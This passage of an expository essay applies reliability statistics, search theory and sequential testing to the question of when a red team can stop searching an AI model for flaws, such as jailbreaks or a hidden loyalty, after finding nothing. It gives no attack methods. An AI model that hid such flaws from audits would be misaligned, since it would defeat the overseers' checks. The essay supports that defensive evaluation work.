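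This applies even when the change was a repair. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. The faults that are easiest to find are also repaired first. After 40 failures in one command and control system they examined, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. A hit rate estimated from flaws found in early versions is therefore likely to be too high for the flaws that remain.

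A bound on the hit rate also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Suppose 180 of the 200 empty trials were about programming and 20 about medicine, while half of real use is medical. The 95% bound from the medical trials alone is 14%. Even if programming questions never trigger the flaw, it could still appear in 7% of real conversations, nearly five times the 1.49% bound from pooling all 200 trials. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, developed formulas that let testers revise an estimate when their assumptions about use change. The correction requires good information about what users send, and it can't make up for having very few trials on an important kind of input.

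When a team is searching to find out whether a flaw exists, its trials don't need to resemble ordinary use, as Bertolino and Strigini also note, but they must be able to reach the flaw. If there is a 20% chance that an existing flaw lies entirely outside the space the team is searching, the probability of a flaw in the running example can't fall below 2.2%, even after a million empty trials.

All these calculations also assume that the judge notices every hit. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight say in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* that this is rarely true in practice.

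### Why testing alone fell short for aircraft

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants debated what an empty search shows long before anyone red-teamed a language model. Their programs had to be so reliable that the final round of testing was expected to find nothing, and regulators wanted to know how much evidence of reliability that result gave.

Miller and colleagues gave formulas for estimating how likely a program is to fail when random tests have found no failures. The formulas combine the test results with information about the inputs and prior assumptions about the failure rate. In the simplest Bayesian calculation, the tester starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the expected failure rate is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.5% for 200 tests. A prior like this gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero, so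 the tester can never conclude that the program is fault-free, however many tests it passes.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted the Bayesian approach but argued that it exposes how little testing can prove. The requirement they had in mind was for civil aircraft, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion hours. They showed that an observer who brings almost no prior belief to the problem, and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, should put the chance of a further t hours without failure at

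t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50:50 chance of another 1,000. To have the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without seeing a failure.

A stronger prior produces a stronger conclusion, but then the confidence comes mainly from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone must believe beforehand to give a system an even chance of running for a million hours after watching it run for 1,000. In one of their examples, the observer has to start at 46%, so the test raises the probability by four percentage points.

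They also did not think that other evidence closes the gap. If ten earlier products of the same development method had all met the requirement, an observer with no other information should give the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. That leaves about an 8% chance that it won't meet the requirement, which is far too high to support a one-in-a-billion claim. Combining this record with a long test that finds no failures helps, but not dramatically. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that standard statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing.

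Littlewood and Strigini's 20-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), describes opposite lessons that people drew from the infeasibility argument. Some respected engineers rejected probabilities for design faults altogether and wanted better practices instead. Others used the argument to defend the existing rules, under which certifiers checked how developers had built the software but did not quantify its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups. They argued that deciding which practices give better assurance is itself a question about probabilities, and that a calculation is useful even when it reveals weak grounds for confidence.

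They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more tests than in 1993, but it was now uncertain whether the simulation and the program checking the results could be trusted. Language models are also well suited to automated testing, so a team may be able to run three million trials and still have repetitive prompts and an unreliable judge.

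### Replies that start from a possibly perfect system

One reply is to seek evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence that it rarely fails. Bertolino and Strigini consider a program that runs 20 times a second for ten years. To have a 99% chance of never failing, it would need a failure rate per run below one in 100 billion, which no feasible test could demonstrate. A 99% probability that the program has no faults would give the same assurance, and inspections or mathematical proofs can contribute evidence for it.

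Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) built on this idea in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. The probability that a system survives n uses without failure is

P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance that a faulty system fails on one use. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't, so the probability of being fault-free sets a floor under the whole.

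Like q for an undiscovered flaw, p is unknown. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids having to guess p. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method finds the least favourable result among all prior distributions consistent with those beliefs.

In the running example, suppose the team puts the chance of a flaw at 10% but has no opinion about its hit rate. In the worst case, the hit rate is so close to zero that 200 trials would almost certainly miss the flaw. The worst-case posterior probability of a flaw therefore stays at 10% after the empty search. To lower it, the team would have to justify some minimum hit rate.

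The method gives a more useful answer about future trials. After k empty trials, the chance of at least one hit in the next m is

π(1 − q)^k × (1 − (1 − q)^m) / (1 − π + π(1 − q)^k)

A flaw with a high hit rate would probably have turned up already, and one with a very low hit rate will probably stay hidden, so the worst case lies in between. After 200 empty trials, with 200 more of the same kind to come, the team should worry most about a hit rate of around one in 280, which gives a 2.6% chance of a hit. No other hit rate or mixture of hit rates gives a higher chance. Salako and Muhammad (2025) prove the general result behind this calculation in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

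Two hundred trials without a hit are good evidence about the next few hundred similar trials, but almost none about a year of heavy use. The worst-case chance of a hit rises with the number of future trials, from 7.1% over the next 1,800 to 9.5% over the next 20,000, which is close to the original 10%.

Rushby and colleagues use the same pattern to explain how aircraft can be certified after limited testing. An aircraft type may make a hundred million flights or more over its lifetime, but only about 1,000 before certification. Those test flights can't support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but they may support one for the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, the added experience supports a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six. A developer could reason the same way about a staged release of an AI model, provided the model doesn't change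 between stages and someone is watching closely enough to notice any flaw.

Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior used in conservative inference is conservative only for a particular claim. In the running example, assuming a hit rate near zero is the most pessimistic choice when estimating whether the flaw exists, but almost the most optimistic when estimating whether it will appear in the next 200 trials. They also warn that small departures from independence can change the results substantially.

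The method still needs the first number, the probability that there is nothing to find. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the software industry had collected little of the evidence needed to justify such a number. For example, nobody kept records of how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

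## When should a searcher give up?

A search that finds nothing lowers the probability that a flaw exists, but no single probability is the right stopping point for every search. The stopping point depends on the resources the next trial would use and the value of finding the flaw, so a team might sensibly stop at 5% in one search and continue at 0.1% in another. Search theory, a branch of operations research, addresses when to stop together with where to look next.

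### Where to look next

During the Second World War, the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out for the US Navy how ships and aircraft should spread their effort when hunting submarines, and he set out the results in *Search and Screening* (1946). If searchers cross an area at random until they have swept a total equal to its size, his formula gives them only a 63% chance of detecting a target there, because some of their tracks overlap. Doubling the effort raises the chance to 86%. The running example follows almost the same curve. Fifty trials on a flawed model produce one hit on average, but they have only a 64% chance of producing at least one.

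In the simplest problem in Lawrence Stone's textbook *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975), a target sits in one of several places, and a searcher who looks in the right place may still overlook it. The searcher should look next wherever this index is highest:

(probability that the target is there × chance of seeing it if it is) / cost of a look

After searching a place and finding nothing, the searcher multiplies that place's probability by the chance of missing a target that is there, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to one. The index for that place falls, and eventually another place has a higher index.

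To see why the rule works, take two consecutive looks, A and B, in different places. Let P be the chance that a look finds the target, and c its cost. The searcher pays for the second look only if the first one fails, so the expected costs are

- A first: c(A) + (1 − P(A)) × c(B)
- B first: c(B) + (1 − P(B)) × c(A)

Looking at A then B has the same chance of finding the target as looking at B then A, but starting with A is cheaper when P(A)/c(A) is greater than P(B)/c(B). Swapping any two neighbouring looks that are in the wrong order therefore saves money, and repeated swaps lead to the order the index gives.

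The target may also be absent, which the searcher can treat as one more location, one that can't be searched. The probability of absence rises after every failed search. Suppose there is a 6% chance that a flaw exists only in short chats, a 4% chance that it exists only in long agent runs, and a 90% chance that there is no flaw. A chat uses 1 unit of the budget and exposes a flaw of the first kind 2% of the time. An agent run uses 10 units and exposes a flaw of the second kind 10% of the time. The index is 0.0012 for chats and 0.0004 for agent runs, so the team begins with chats. After 55 chats without finding a flaw, it tries an agent run, and from then on it runs about five chats for every agent run. By the first agent run, the probability that there is no flaw has risen from 90% to about 94%.

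The index determines the order of the looks but not when to stop. Milton Chew and Sheldon Ross took up that problem in the late 1960s. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (1969), Ross proved that if a find is worth the same in every place, the searcher should always either look in a place with the highest index or stop. If the value of a find varies by place, the place with the highest index may not be worth searching, in which case the searcher should never look there.

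### Giving up on a single place

With only one place to search, the decision to stop is simple. The next trial produces a find with probability belief × q, where belief is the current probability that the flaw exists. The searcher should stop when

belief × q × value of a find < cost of a trial

The value of a find is the harm the team avoids by learning of the flaw now, minus the cost of dealing with the flaw. This value is convenient to measure in trials. If a trial costs $5 and a find is worth $50,000, a find is worth 10,000 trials.

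At that value, the running example has a threshold of 1/(0.02 × 10,000), or 0.5%. The team's belief starts at 10% and first falls below 0.5% after 154 empty trials. The team should stop then, leaving 46 of its 200 budgeted trials unused.

A searcher can safely look only one trial ahead because a failure never makes the next trial more promising. Once a trial isn't worth running, no later one will be. This also holds when the hit rate is uncertain, because each failure then lowers both the probability that the flaw exists and its likely hit rate if it does.

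With the lopsided Beta(0.2, 9.8) distribution for the hit rate, which also averages 2%, the team should stop after 115 empty trials. It still puts the chance that the flaw exists at 6.2%. If the flaw exists, the next trial has only a one in 625 chance of exposing it, so the overall chance of a find is just under one in 10,000. The team stops because the search has become unproductive, but the flaw may well exist, so it would be wrong to report the model as clean.

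| Value of a find, in trials | Hit rate fixed at 2%: empty trials before stopping | Belief at that point | Hit rate from Beta(0.2, 9.8): empty trials before stopping | Belief at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 | 5.0% | 8 | 8.9% |
| 10,000 | 154 | 0.5% | 115 | 6.2% |
| 100,000 | 268 | 0.05% | 852 | 4.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 382 | 0.005% | about 5,900 | 3.0% |

Uncertainty about the hit rate can lengthen the search as well as shorten it. When a find is worth 100,000 trials, a team that knows the hit rate can stop after 268 because it has almost ruled out the flaw by then. A team that is unsure of the hit rate can't yet rule out the flaw, and the stakes are high enough to justify hundreds more trials despite the small chance of success.

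When the hit rate is known, multiplying the value of a find by ten adds only about 114 trials to the best stopping point, so a rough estimate of the value is often good enough. Suppose a find is worth 10,000 trials. Stopping after 154 trials then gives an expected net gain equal to about 812 trials, compared with 773 for stopping after 100 and 797 for using the full 200. Either mistake reduces the expected gain by less than 5%.

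You can also run the calculation in reverse, from a cap to the value of a find that would justify it. In the running example, a cap of 200 is right if a find is worth roughly 25,000 trials. If a trial costs $5, a team that chose 200 because it was a round number has in effect valued a find at about $125,000, and can check whether it agrees with that figure.

### Several places

When there is more than one place to look, a search can be worth starting even though its first look loses money on average.

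Suppose a target is equally likely to be in either of two places. Each look costs 1, and finding the target earns 1.8. A look in the right place always finds it. The first look has an expected gain of 0.5 × 1.8 − 1 = −0.1, so a searcher who considers only the next look will never begin. But if the first look fails, the target must be in the other place, and the second look is certain to earn a net 0.8. A plan to search until the target is found costs 1.5 on average, because the second look is needed only half the time. The plan always earns 1.8, so its expected gain is 0.3.

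Possible absence weakens this argument, because a failure in the first place no longer guarantees success in the second:

| Chance that the target is absent | Expected gain from one look | Expected gain from a plan of two looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| 10% | −0.19 | +0.07 |
| 20% | −0.28 | −0.16 |

The plan breaks even when the chance of absence is about 13%.

The size of the one-step rule's error depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a hidden loyalty could concern any one of ten subjects, each equally likely, and one interview on the right subject would certainly expose it. If the loyalty has a 90% chance of existing, the one-step rule justifies starting only when a find is worth more than 11.1 interviews, but a plan to work through all ten subjects until the loyalty is found is worthwhile above 6.6. If the chance is 10%, the two thresholds are 100 and 95.5.

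So the one-step rule is nearly right for an audit that will probably find nothing. It is much less reliable in a hunt for jailbreaks, where the prior probability that one exists is high, so each failure makes the remaining approaches look noticeably more promising. A team that judged each approach separately could abandon a search that was worth doing as a whole.

Finding the best stopping point takes little computation. The search ends at the first hit, so a searcher who is still looking has seen only failures. A plan is therefore just a list of looks with a stopping point. If all finds are worth the same, the searcher can put the looks in index order, calculate the expected gain for every possible stopping point, and choose the one with the highest gain. If no stopping point has a positive expected gain, the searcher shouldn't start.

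### When a single look proves nothing

In the problems above, an empty place never produces a hit, so one hit proves the target is there. But real judges sometimes flag harmless replies. In *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop*, Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2014) studied a search in which any observation could have come from a place with or without the target.

Their searcher chooses among M places, and the target is in one of them or in none. The searcher knows the noise distribution, meaning how often each possible observation occurs when the target isn't there, but doesn't know what observations of the target look like. The searcher tries to name the right place, or correctly declare the target missing, with as few observations as possible.

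The scheme has two layers. In the inner layer, the searcher observes one place repeatedly and compares the results with the known noise. If the difference exceeds a threshold, which rises slowly as observations accumulate, the searcher concludes that the target is there. If the difference hasn't exceeded the threshold by the time the searcher reaches a high cap on observations, the searcher concludes that the target is not there.

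The outer layer keeps a score for each place, equal to the number of "there" verdicts minus the number of "not there" verdicts. The searcher usually returns to the place with the highest positive score. If no score is positive, the searcher visits all the places equally often. At longer and longer intervals, the searcher also checks every place in turn, so that an early mistake can't hide the target permanently. The search ends when one place has a big enough lead, or when "not there" verdicts lead by enough at every place.

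The inner test needs far more observations when the target is absent than when it is present. A setting, a, keeps the chance of a false "there" verdict at or below 1/a. When the target is present, the average number of observations grows with the logarithm of a, while the cap on observations grows slightly faster than a × log(a). Tightening the false-alarm limit from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore roughly doubles the average number of observations needed to recognise a target that is there, but makes the cap at least 2,000 times larger.

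For comparison, Nitinawarat and Veeravalli worked out the best possible performance for a searcher who does know what the target looks like. If ε is the largest acceptable chance of a wrong conclusion, and ε is very small, the expected number of observations is close to

- target present: log(1/ε) / D(target‖noise)
- target missing: M × log(1/ε) / D(noise‖target)

D is the relative entropy between two distributions, which measures how strongly an average observation from the first distribution favours the first over the second. The factor of M appears because a searcher has to clear every place before declaring the target missing, but can concentrate on the right place after finding it.

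Suppose there are ten places to search, and a judge flags 2% of replies in the place with the flaw and 0.5% everywhere else. For a 1% chance of error, the formulas give about 360 observations if the flaw is present and about 5,600 if it is missing. These figures are rough because the formulas become exact only as the chance of error approaches zero, but the second figure is about 16 times the first.

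The main theorem is that the scheme matches the first formula even if the searcher doesn't know what the target looks like. In this limit, that knowledge gives no advantage if the target is there. It matters only when the target is missing. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli show that no scheme can then match the second formula for every possible target, because an unknown target might look almost exactly like noise. A red-team looking for a flaw nobody has seen faces the same difficulty. It can recognise a strong signal without a description of the flaw, but to conclude efficiently that nothing is there, it needs some idea of how visible the flaw would be.

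When the target is present, a scheme that fixes the sequence of places in advance and visits each equally often takes M times as many observations as their scheme.

The theorem assumes independent observations, a target that stays in one place, and noise whose distribution the searcher knows exactly. A team could estimate the noise by running its judge on models it has good reason to think are sound. The scheme also controls the chance of error without accounting for whether the answer is worth the effort, so it can prescribe searching long after the give-up rule would have stopped.

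### When results come in degrees

A red team may want the most serious failure it can find, rather than just any failure. It can always report the worst failure found so far, and must decide whether another trial is likely enough to turn up a worse one. Economists study the same problem in job hunting, where a worker can keep the current job while applying for others.

Lehrer and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, asked when a searcher of this kind can safely look only one step ahead. Each draw costs the same and produces a value from one of two distributions, one better than the other. The searcher doesn't know which distribution it is drawing from, but learns about it from the results. If a result doesn't beat the best so far, the searcher finds out only that it fell short. Lehrer and Li call such a result "censored", a different meaning from the earlier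 one, which was a run that reached its cap without a hit.

In one of their examples, a worker's current job has value 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, and each application costs 1. In a good market, jobs of value 3 and 4 each come up 40% of the time. In a bad market, each comes up 10% of the time. The worker is initially 95% sure that the market is good, so the expected improvement from one application is 1.155, which is more than it costs. Each rejection multiplies the odds of a bad market by four. The expected improvement falls to 1.04 after one rejection and 0.79 after two. The worker then stops because applying costs more than the expected improvement, although the market is still more likely to be good than bad (54% to 46%).

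Stopping is right in this example because the expected improvement from one more application can't rise again. Lehrer and Li show that if this holds for every possible result, the searcher should stop as soon as the expected improvement is no greater than the cost.

It isn't always true, because a good result has two opposite effects. It raises the standard that the next result has to beat, which makes searching less attractive. It may also suggest that the better distribution is the true one, which makes searching more attractive. Lehrer and Li's first theorem covers pairs of distributions where low values are more likely under the worse one and high values under the better one, with a single crossover between them. The one-step improvement can then never rise if and only if, for every result that beats the best so far and is more likely under the better distribution,

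loss from the higher standard ≥ (fall in the probability of the worse distribution) × (advantage of the better distribution at the new standard)

The last term is the difference between the expected improvements that the two distributions offer once the searcher holds the new result.

Another of their examples does not meet this condition. The values run from 1 to 3, and the searcher holds a 1 and is 90% sure of the worse distribution, under which 98% of results are 1s. The expected improvement from one more look is 0.081. If that look turns up a 2, the probability of the worse distribution drops to a third, and the expected improvement rises to 0.123. If each look costs 0.0815, the next one loses 0.0005 on average, but the chance that it reveals better prospects is worth about 0.0011, so the searcher should continue past the point where the one-step rule would stop.

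The condition becomes much stricter if the searcher sees every result in full, including those that fall short. By the second theorem, the one-step improvement is then guaranteed never to rise only if the highest possible value is the only result that can make the searcher more optimistic. More information still can't leave a searcher worse off, since the searcher can ignore it. But it gives the searcher more reasons to revise a decision to stop, and makes a simple cut-off less likely to be the best rule.

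When a team is searching one place and its judge reports only "hit" or "no hit", a failed trial gives the team no reason to become more hopeful. A near miss might, so a team whose judge also reports near misses should be slower to stop searching just because a single trial doesn't look worthwhile.

Lehrer and Li's exact conditions apply to two candidate distributions, and with more than two, the one-step improvement may rise. Their model also excludes the possibility that there is nothing to find, because every look produces something of value and the searcher is unsure only about how good the prospects are.

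### An invasive weed in Queensland

Ecologists have used this kind of reasoning to decide when to stop looking for invasive species. When surveys no longer find a species, it may be gone, or the surveys may have missed a few survivors.

Cacho, Hester and Spring (2007), in *Applying search theory to determine the feasibility of eradicating an invasive population*, used search theory in simulations of weed control. They treated search effort as the decision to be made and calculated the resulting costs for weeds with different lifespans, seed lifespans and fertility. In their framework, detectability depends on the plant, the searcher's ability and the surroundings.

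In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) objected to declaring a weed eradicated by convention, by how long its seeds are thought to survive, or at an arbitrary 5% or 1% chance that it remains. They proposed stopping after the number of consecutive years of empty surveys that minimises the total expected cost, including the damage if the weed escapes after a premature declaration. A simple rule of thumb gave answers close to those of an exact calculation.

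Regan and colleagues applied the method to *Helenium amarum*, a North American annual first found in south-east Queensland in 1953. The main infestation covered more than 50 hectares, and eradicating it took 39 years. For the range of values they considered plausible, they judged that the managers had been cautious and had not stopped the programme too soon.

Suppose a weed has an 80% chance of surviving each year after its last sighting, and an annual survey detects it half the time if it is there. The chance that it remains is 67% after one empty survey, 17% after three and 3% after five. Under the give-up rule, the searcher stops after eight empty surveys if finding the weed would save 1,000 times the cost of a survey, and after eleven if it would save 10,000 times the cost.

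Part of that fall comes from the weed dying out on its own, but a flaw in an unchanged language model does not disappear over time. For a model, only trials that find nothing count as evidence that the flaw is absent.

Rout, Salomon and McCarthy (2009), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, credit the 2006 paper as the first to treat the problem as a decision about costs. They point out that two of its inputs, the chance of detecting the species and its chance of persisting, are often hard to estimate.

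Many managers use a target probability instead. Landcare Research's *Knowing when to walk away* bases the decision on how confident the managers were before the surveys, how hard they looked, and how confident they want to be before declaring success. Past campaigns can help set the starting confidence. The Database of Island Invasive Species Eradications lists over 1,550 eradication events, of which 1,081, or about 70%, succeeded. A manager who starts out 70% confident and wants to be 95% sure needs a search with an 88% chance of finding survivors if any remain. If the starting confidence is 90%, a 53% chance is enough.

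Choosing a target probability implicitly puts a value on finding a flaw, even though targets are attractive because the losses from a mistake, such as damage to native species or to an agency's reputation, are hard to value. In the running example, stopping when the chance of a flaw falls to 5% is the right decision if finding one is worth about 1,000 trials, and stopping at 1% is right if finding one is worth about 5,000.

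## What do sequential tests add to a fixed budget?

A team can use the value of a find to decide when to stop only if someone can estimate that value. If the team can't agree on an estimate, it can choose how often it is willing to be wrong and stop as soon as its results meet that standard. This is called a sequential test because its length depends on the results as they come in. In a fixed-sample test, the team runs a set number of trials and draws a conclusion at the end.

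Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) set out the standard sequential test, which began as wartime research for the US government. A companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), leaves the investigator to decide what risks of a wrong decision are acceptable.

### Wald's test, step by step

The team starts with two hypotheses about how often the judge will score a trial as a hit. The rate is p₀ if the model is sound and p₁ if it is flawed. The team also chooses two error rates: α, the chance of calling a sound model flawed, and β, the chance of calling a flawed model sound.

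After each trial, the team updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be if the model were flawed than if it were sound. The ratio starts at 1. A hit multiplies it by p₁/p₀, and a failed trial multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). The team then does one of three things:

- if the ratio is (1 − β)/α or more, it stops and calls the model flawed
- if the ratio is β/(1 − α) or less, it stops and calls the model sound
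- otherwise, it runs another trial

To see where the boundaries come from, call the upper one A. Any series of results that ends there is at least A times as probable for a flawed model as for a sound one. Flawed models reach A with probability 1 − β, so sound models reach it with probability at most (1 − β)/A. Setting this limit equal to α gives A = (1 − β)/α, and the same argument gives the lower boundary. The formulas are slightly approximate because the last trial usually takes the ratio past a boundary.

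Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest trials on average of any test with error rates at least as low, whether the true hit rate is p₀ or p₁. Their proof doesn't cover other hit rates.

### With a perfect judge

If the judge never errs, a sound model never produces a hit, so p₀ is zero. A single hit then makes the ratio infinite, and the team calls the model flawed. Each failed trial multiplies the ratio by 1 − p₁. Since there are no false alarms, α is zero and the lower boundary is simply β. The team calls the model sound once (1 − p₁)^n ≤ β, which takes

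n = ln β / ln(1 − p₁)

trials, rounded up. So Wald's test reduces to first-hit stopping with a cap. For a detectable rate of 1% and a miss probability of 5%, the cap is 299 trials, the same number that the zero-hit bound gives after an empty search.

A budget therefore determines which flaws a search is likely to catch. With 200 trials, a team has a 95% chance of catching a flaw with a 1.5% hit rate, but it would miss a flaw with a 1% hit rate 13% of the time and one with a 0.5% hit rate 37% of the time. If the team only needs to catch the 2% flaw of the running example, with a 5% miss probability, 149 trials are enough.

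In this case, no other stopping rule can shorten the search of a sound model, because any rule that stopped after fewer failed attempts would miss too many flawed models.

Wald's cap depends on neither the prior nor the value of a find, so it is 149 trials whether the flaw has a 1% or a 90% chance of existing. By contrast, the give-up rule from search theory allows 154 trials if a find is worth 10,000 trials and 268 if it is worth 100,000. A team using Wald's test would have to account for the higher stakes itself by choosing a smaller β.

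### With a judge that raises false alarms

Suppose the judge scores 1% of trials on a sound model as hits and 5% on a flawed one, and the team wants both error rates at 5%. The boundaries for the likelihood ratio are then 19 and 1/19. Each hit multiplies the ratio by 5, and each trial without a hit multiplies it by about 0.96.

The team calls the model flawed if two hits within the first eight trials take the ratio past 19. It calls the model sound after 72 trials without a hit, when the ratio falls below 1/19. One hit before then delays that verdict to trial 112, and each further hit delays it by another 40 trials. Accendo Reliability, a reliability engineering site, uses the same two rates in a factory inspection example but accepts a 10% chance of passing a bad batch. If the team accepted the same risk of passing a flawed model, it could call the model sound after 55 trials without a hit.

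Wald's test takes about 112 trials on average for a sound model and 79 for a flawed one. A fixed-sample test of similar accuracy, in which five or more hits count as "flawed", needs 181. So with an imperfect judge, sequential testing can save trials even when there is nothing to find, because early results vary between sound models. About 48% of them produce no hits in the first 72 trials and need no more testing. The others need more trials to outweigh their false alarms.

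The savings hold only on average. About 13% of tests on sound models and 8% of tests on flawed ones run past 181 trials, and Wald's test has no upper limit on the number of trials. Standards for factory inspection add a limit. The ISO (2017) standard for sequential sampling includes a step for finding "curtailment values", which cap the test's length.

Sequential tests take longest when the true hit rate is between the two hypotheses. A flaw that produces hits in 2.5% of trials would take roughly 160 trials on average, and the test would be about equally likely to reach either verdict. Similarly, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, that a sequential comparison of two closely matched models may take almost the full benchmark. They also point out that testing in stages can take longer by the clock, even if it uses fewer trials. A team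 that could run all 181 trials at once overnight may not want to wait for each result before starting the next trial.

Near-duplicate trials are more dangerous here than in a search with a perfect judge. The description of BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* warns that the plans assume faults occur randomly and independently. Suppose the team runs each prompt twice with slightly different wording, and the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions. One mistake then produces two false alarms, which are enough to reject a sound model if they occur in the first eight trials. The chance of that is 3.9%, compared with 0.3% if the trials are independent.

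### Tests that never conclude "sound"

Teams often don't follow a stopping rule. Instead, they look at the results every day and decide whether to carry on. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval is reliable only if the tester chooses the number of queries in advance. Its guarantee may fail if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop.

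The noisy judge example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the team runs an ordinary significance test after every trial to check whether the hit rate is above 1%, and stops the first time the result is significant at the 5% level. A single hit in the first five trials would be enough to stop the search and call the model flawed. Within 200 trials, the team would call about 14% of sound models flawed, nearly three times the 5% error rate it intended.

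Herbert Robbins and his collaborators developed "tests of power one" in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls* (2025). These tests keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below α, however long they run, and are certain to detect a real effect eventually. Darling and Robbins published some early examples in 1968.

*Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) describes a test of power one as Wald's test with β set to zero. This moves the lower boundary to zero, which the likelihood ratio can reach only if the team sees a result that a flawed model could not produce. Without such a result, the team can stop and call the model flawed but can never call it sound. If the team must eventually catch every flawed model, it can't stop after a run of failed attempts and call the model sound, because some flawed models would produce the same run.

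If the judge makes no errors, a test of power one amounts to running trials until the first hit, with no cap on their number. It eventually catches any model with a flaw that the trials can reach, but it never ends on a sound model.

### Betting against a sound model

Modern sequential tests use an *e-process*, which can be thought of as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on each trial that the model is flawed. The odds are set so that if the model is sound, the gambler can't expect to make money, no matter when they stop. In that case, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. With α at 5%, the gambler needs $20 to conclude that the model is flawed.

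For the noisy judge, the likelihood ratio is already an e-process. A hit multiplies the money by 5, and a failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.99. On a sound model, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the bets are fair. On a flawed model with a 5% hit rate, the money tends to grow.

A sequential test lets the team stop for any reason, such as reaching the launch date or running out of money, and still control its false-alarm rate. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) states that "no extraneous stopping criterion can affect the validity of the test", provided the tester rejects the hypothesis only when the e-process has reached 1/α. This guarantee covers only the verdict that the model is flawed. If the team stops before the e-process reaches 1/α, it has no error rate for the claim that the model is sound, however low the e-process is.

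An e-process detects a flaw faster when its bets closely match the flaw's hit rate. According to *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023), the expected time to detection is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate of the e-process. The bets above assume a 5% hit rate. If the flaw's hit rate is 3%, the gambler's money grows only a fifth as fast as it would at 5%. If it is 2%, the money tends to shrink, even though the model produces twice as many hits as a sound one would. The gambler could spread the money over bets on many possible hit rates, but each bet would then start with less.

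*Power one sequential tests exist for weakly compact P against P^c* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a single e-process can eventually detect every alternative, even if some are arbitrarily close to the hypothesis being tested. The theorem gives no single time limit that holds for all alternatives, so a team can't use it to decide when it has done enough.

Being able to stop at any time can also make a test less likely to detect an effect within a given budget. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) compares three tests on the same simulated problem. With a cap of about 500 observations, a fixed-sample test detected an effect of a particular size 90% of the time, and a typical e-process detected it 44% of the time. Such e-processes often need nearly twice as many observations to match a fixed-sample test. The paper proposes a method based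 on predicting what the fixed-sample test would decide, which detected the effect 91% of the time with about 2% more observations.

### Futility stops

Partway through a clinical trial, an independent committee can use the data so far to estimate the *conditional power*, the chance that the trial will end with a positive result if the treatment works as well as the trial's designers hoped. If that chance is too low, the committee may stop the trial for futility. This spares patients a treatment that probably doesn't work and frees money for other trials.

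Futility stops always reduce power, the chance of detecting a real effect, because some of the stopped trials would have ended with a positive result. The loss is limited if the committee stops a trial only when its conditional power is below a threshold, γ. Each effective treatment it abandons had at least a 1 − γ chance of failing the full trial, so the miss probability can't rise above β/(1 − γ), where β is the miss probability without futility stops. With γ at 20%, a miss probability of 5% can rise to 6.25% at most.

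With the noisy judge, the team could add a futility stop to the fixed plan of 181 trials by looking at the results after trial 90. The table compares two versions of this design with Wald's test and an e-process that the team abandons at trial 181.

| Plan | Average trials, sound model | Average trials, flawed model | Sound models called flawed | Flawed models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 181 trials | 181 | 181 | 3.6% | 4.9% |
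| Fixed, but stop at trial 90 if there are no hits | 144 | 180 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Fixed, but stop at trial 90 if there is at most one hit | 111 | 176 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Wald's test | 112 | 79 | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| E-process with a cap of 181 | 178 | 78 | 2.6% | 11% |

The cautious futility stop is worth using because it cuts the average search of a sound model by a fifth and misses only one more flawed model in 200. The stricter version saves almost twice as many trials but misses far more flaws. Wald's test saves about as many trials on sound models as the stricter version, but avoids the extra misses by running longer when the results are ambiguous. The e-process finds flaws as quickly as Wald's test but saves almost no trials on sound models.

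Wald's test loses some of its advantage for a team that can't run more than 181 trials, because one sound model in eight would still have no verdict at that point. A fixed plan with a cautious futility stop would be easier to schedule.

With a perfect judge, a futility stop is just a lower cap. In the running example, stopping after 100 empty trials instead of 200 raises the miss probability from 1.8% to 13%. The team also can't simply borrow a threshold from medicine. Some trial committees average the chance of success over their beliefs about the treatment, including the possibility that it doesn't work. In the running example, the chance of finding a flaw in 200 trials is 9.8% before the search begins, so a rule that stops whenever this chance is below 10% would prevent the audit from starting.

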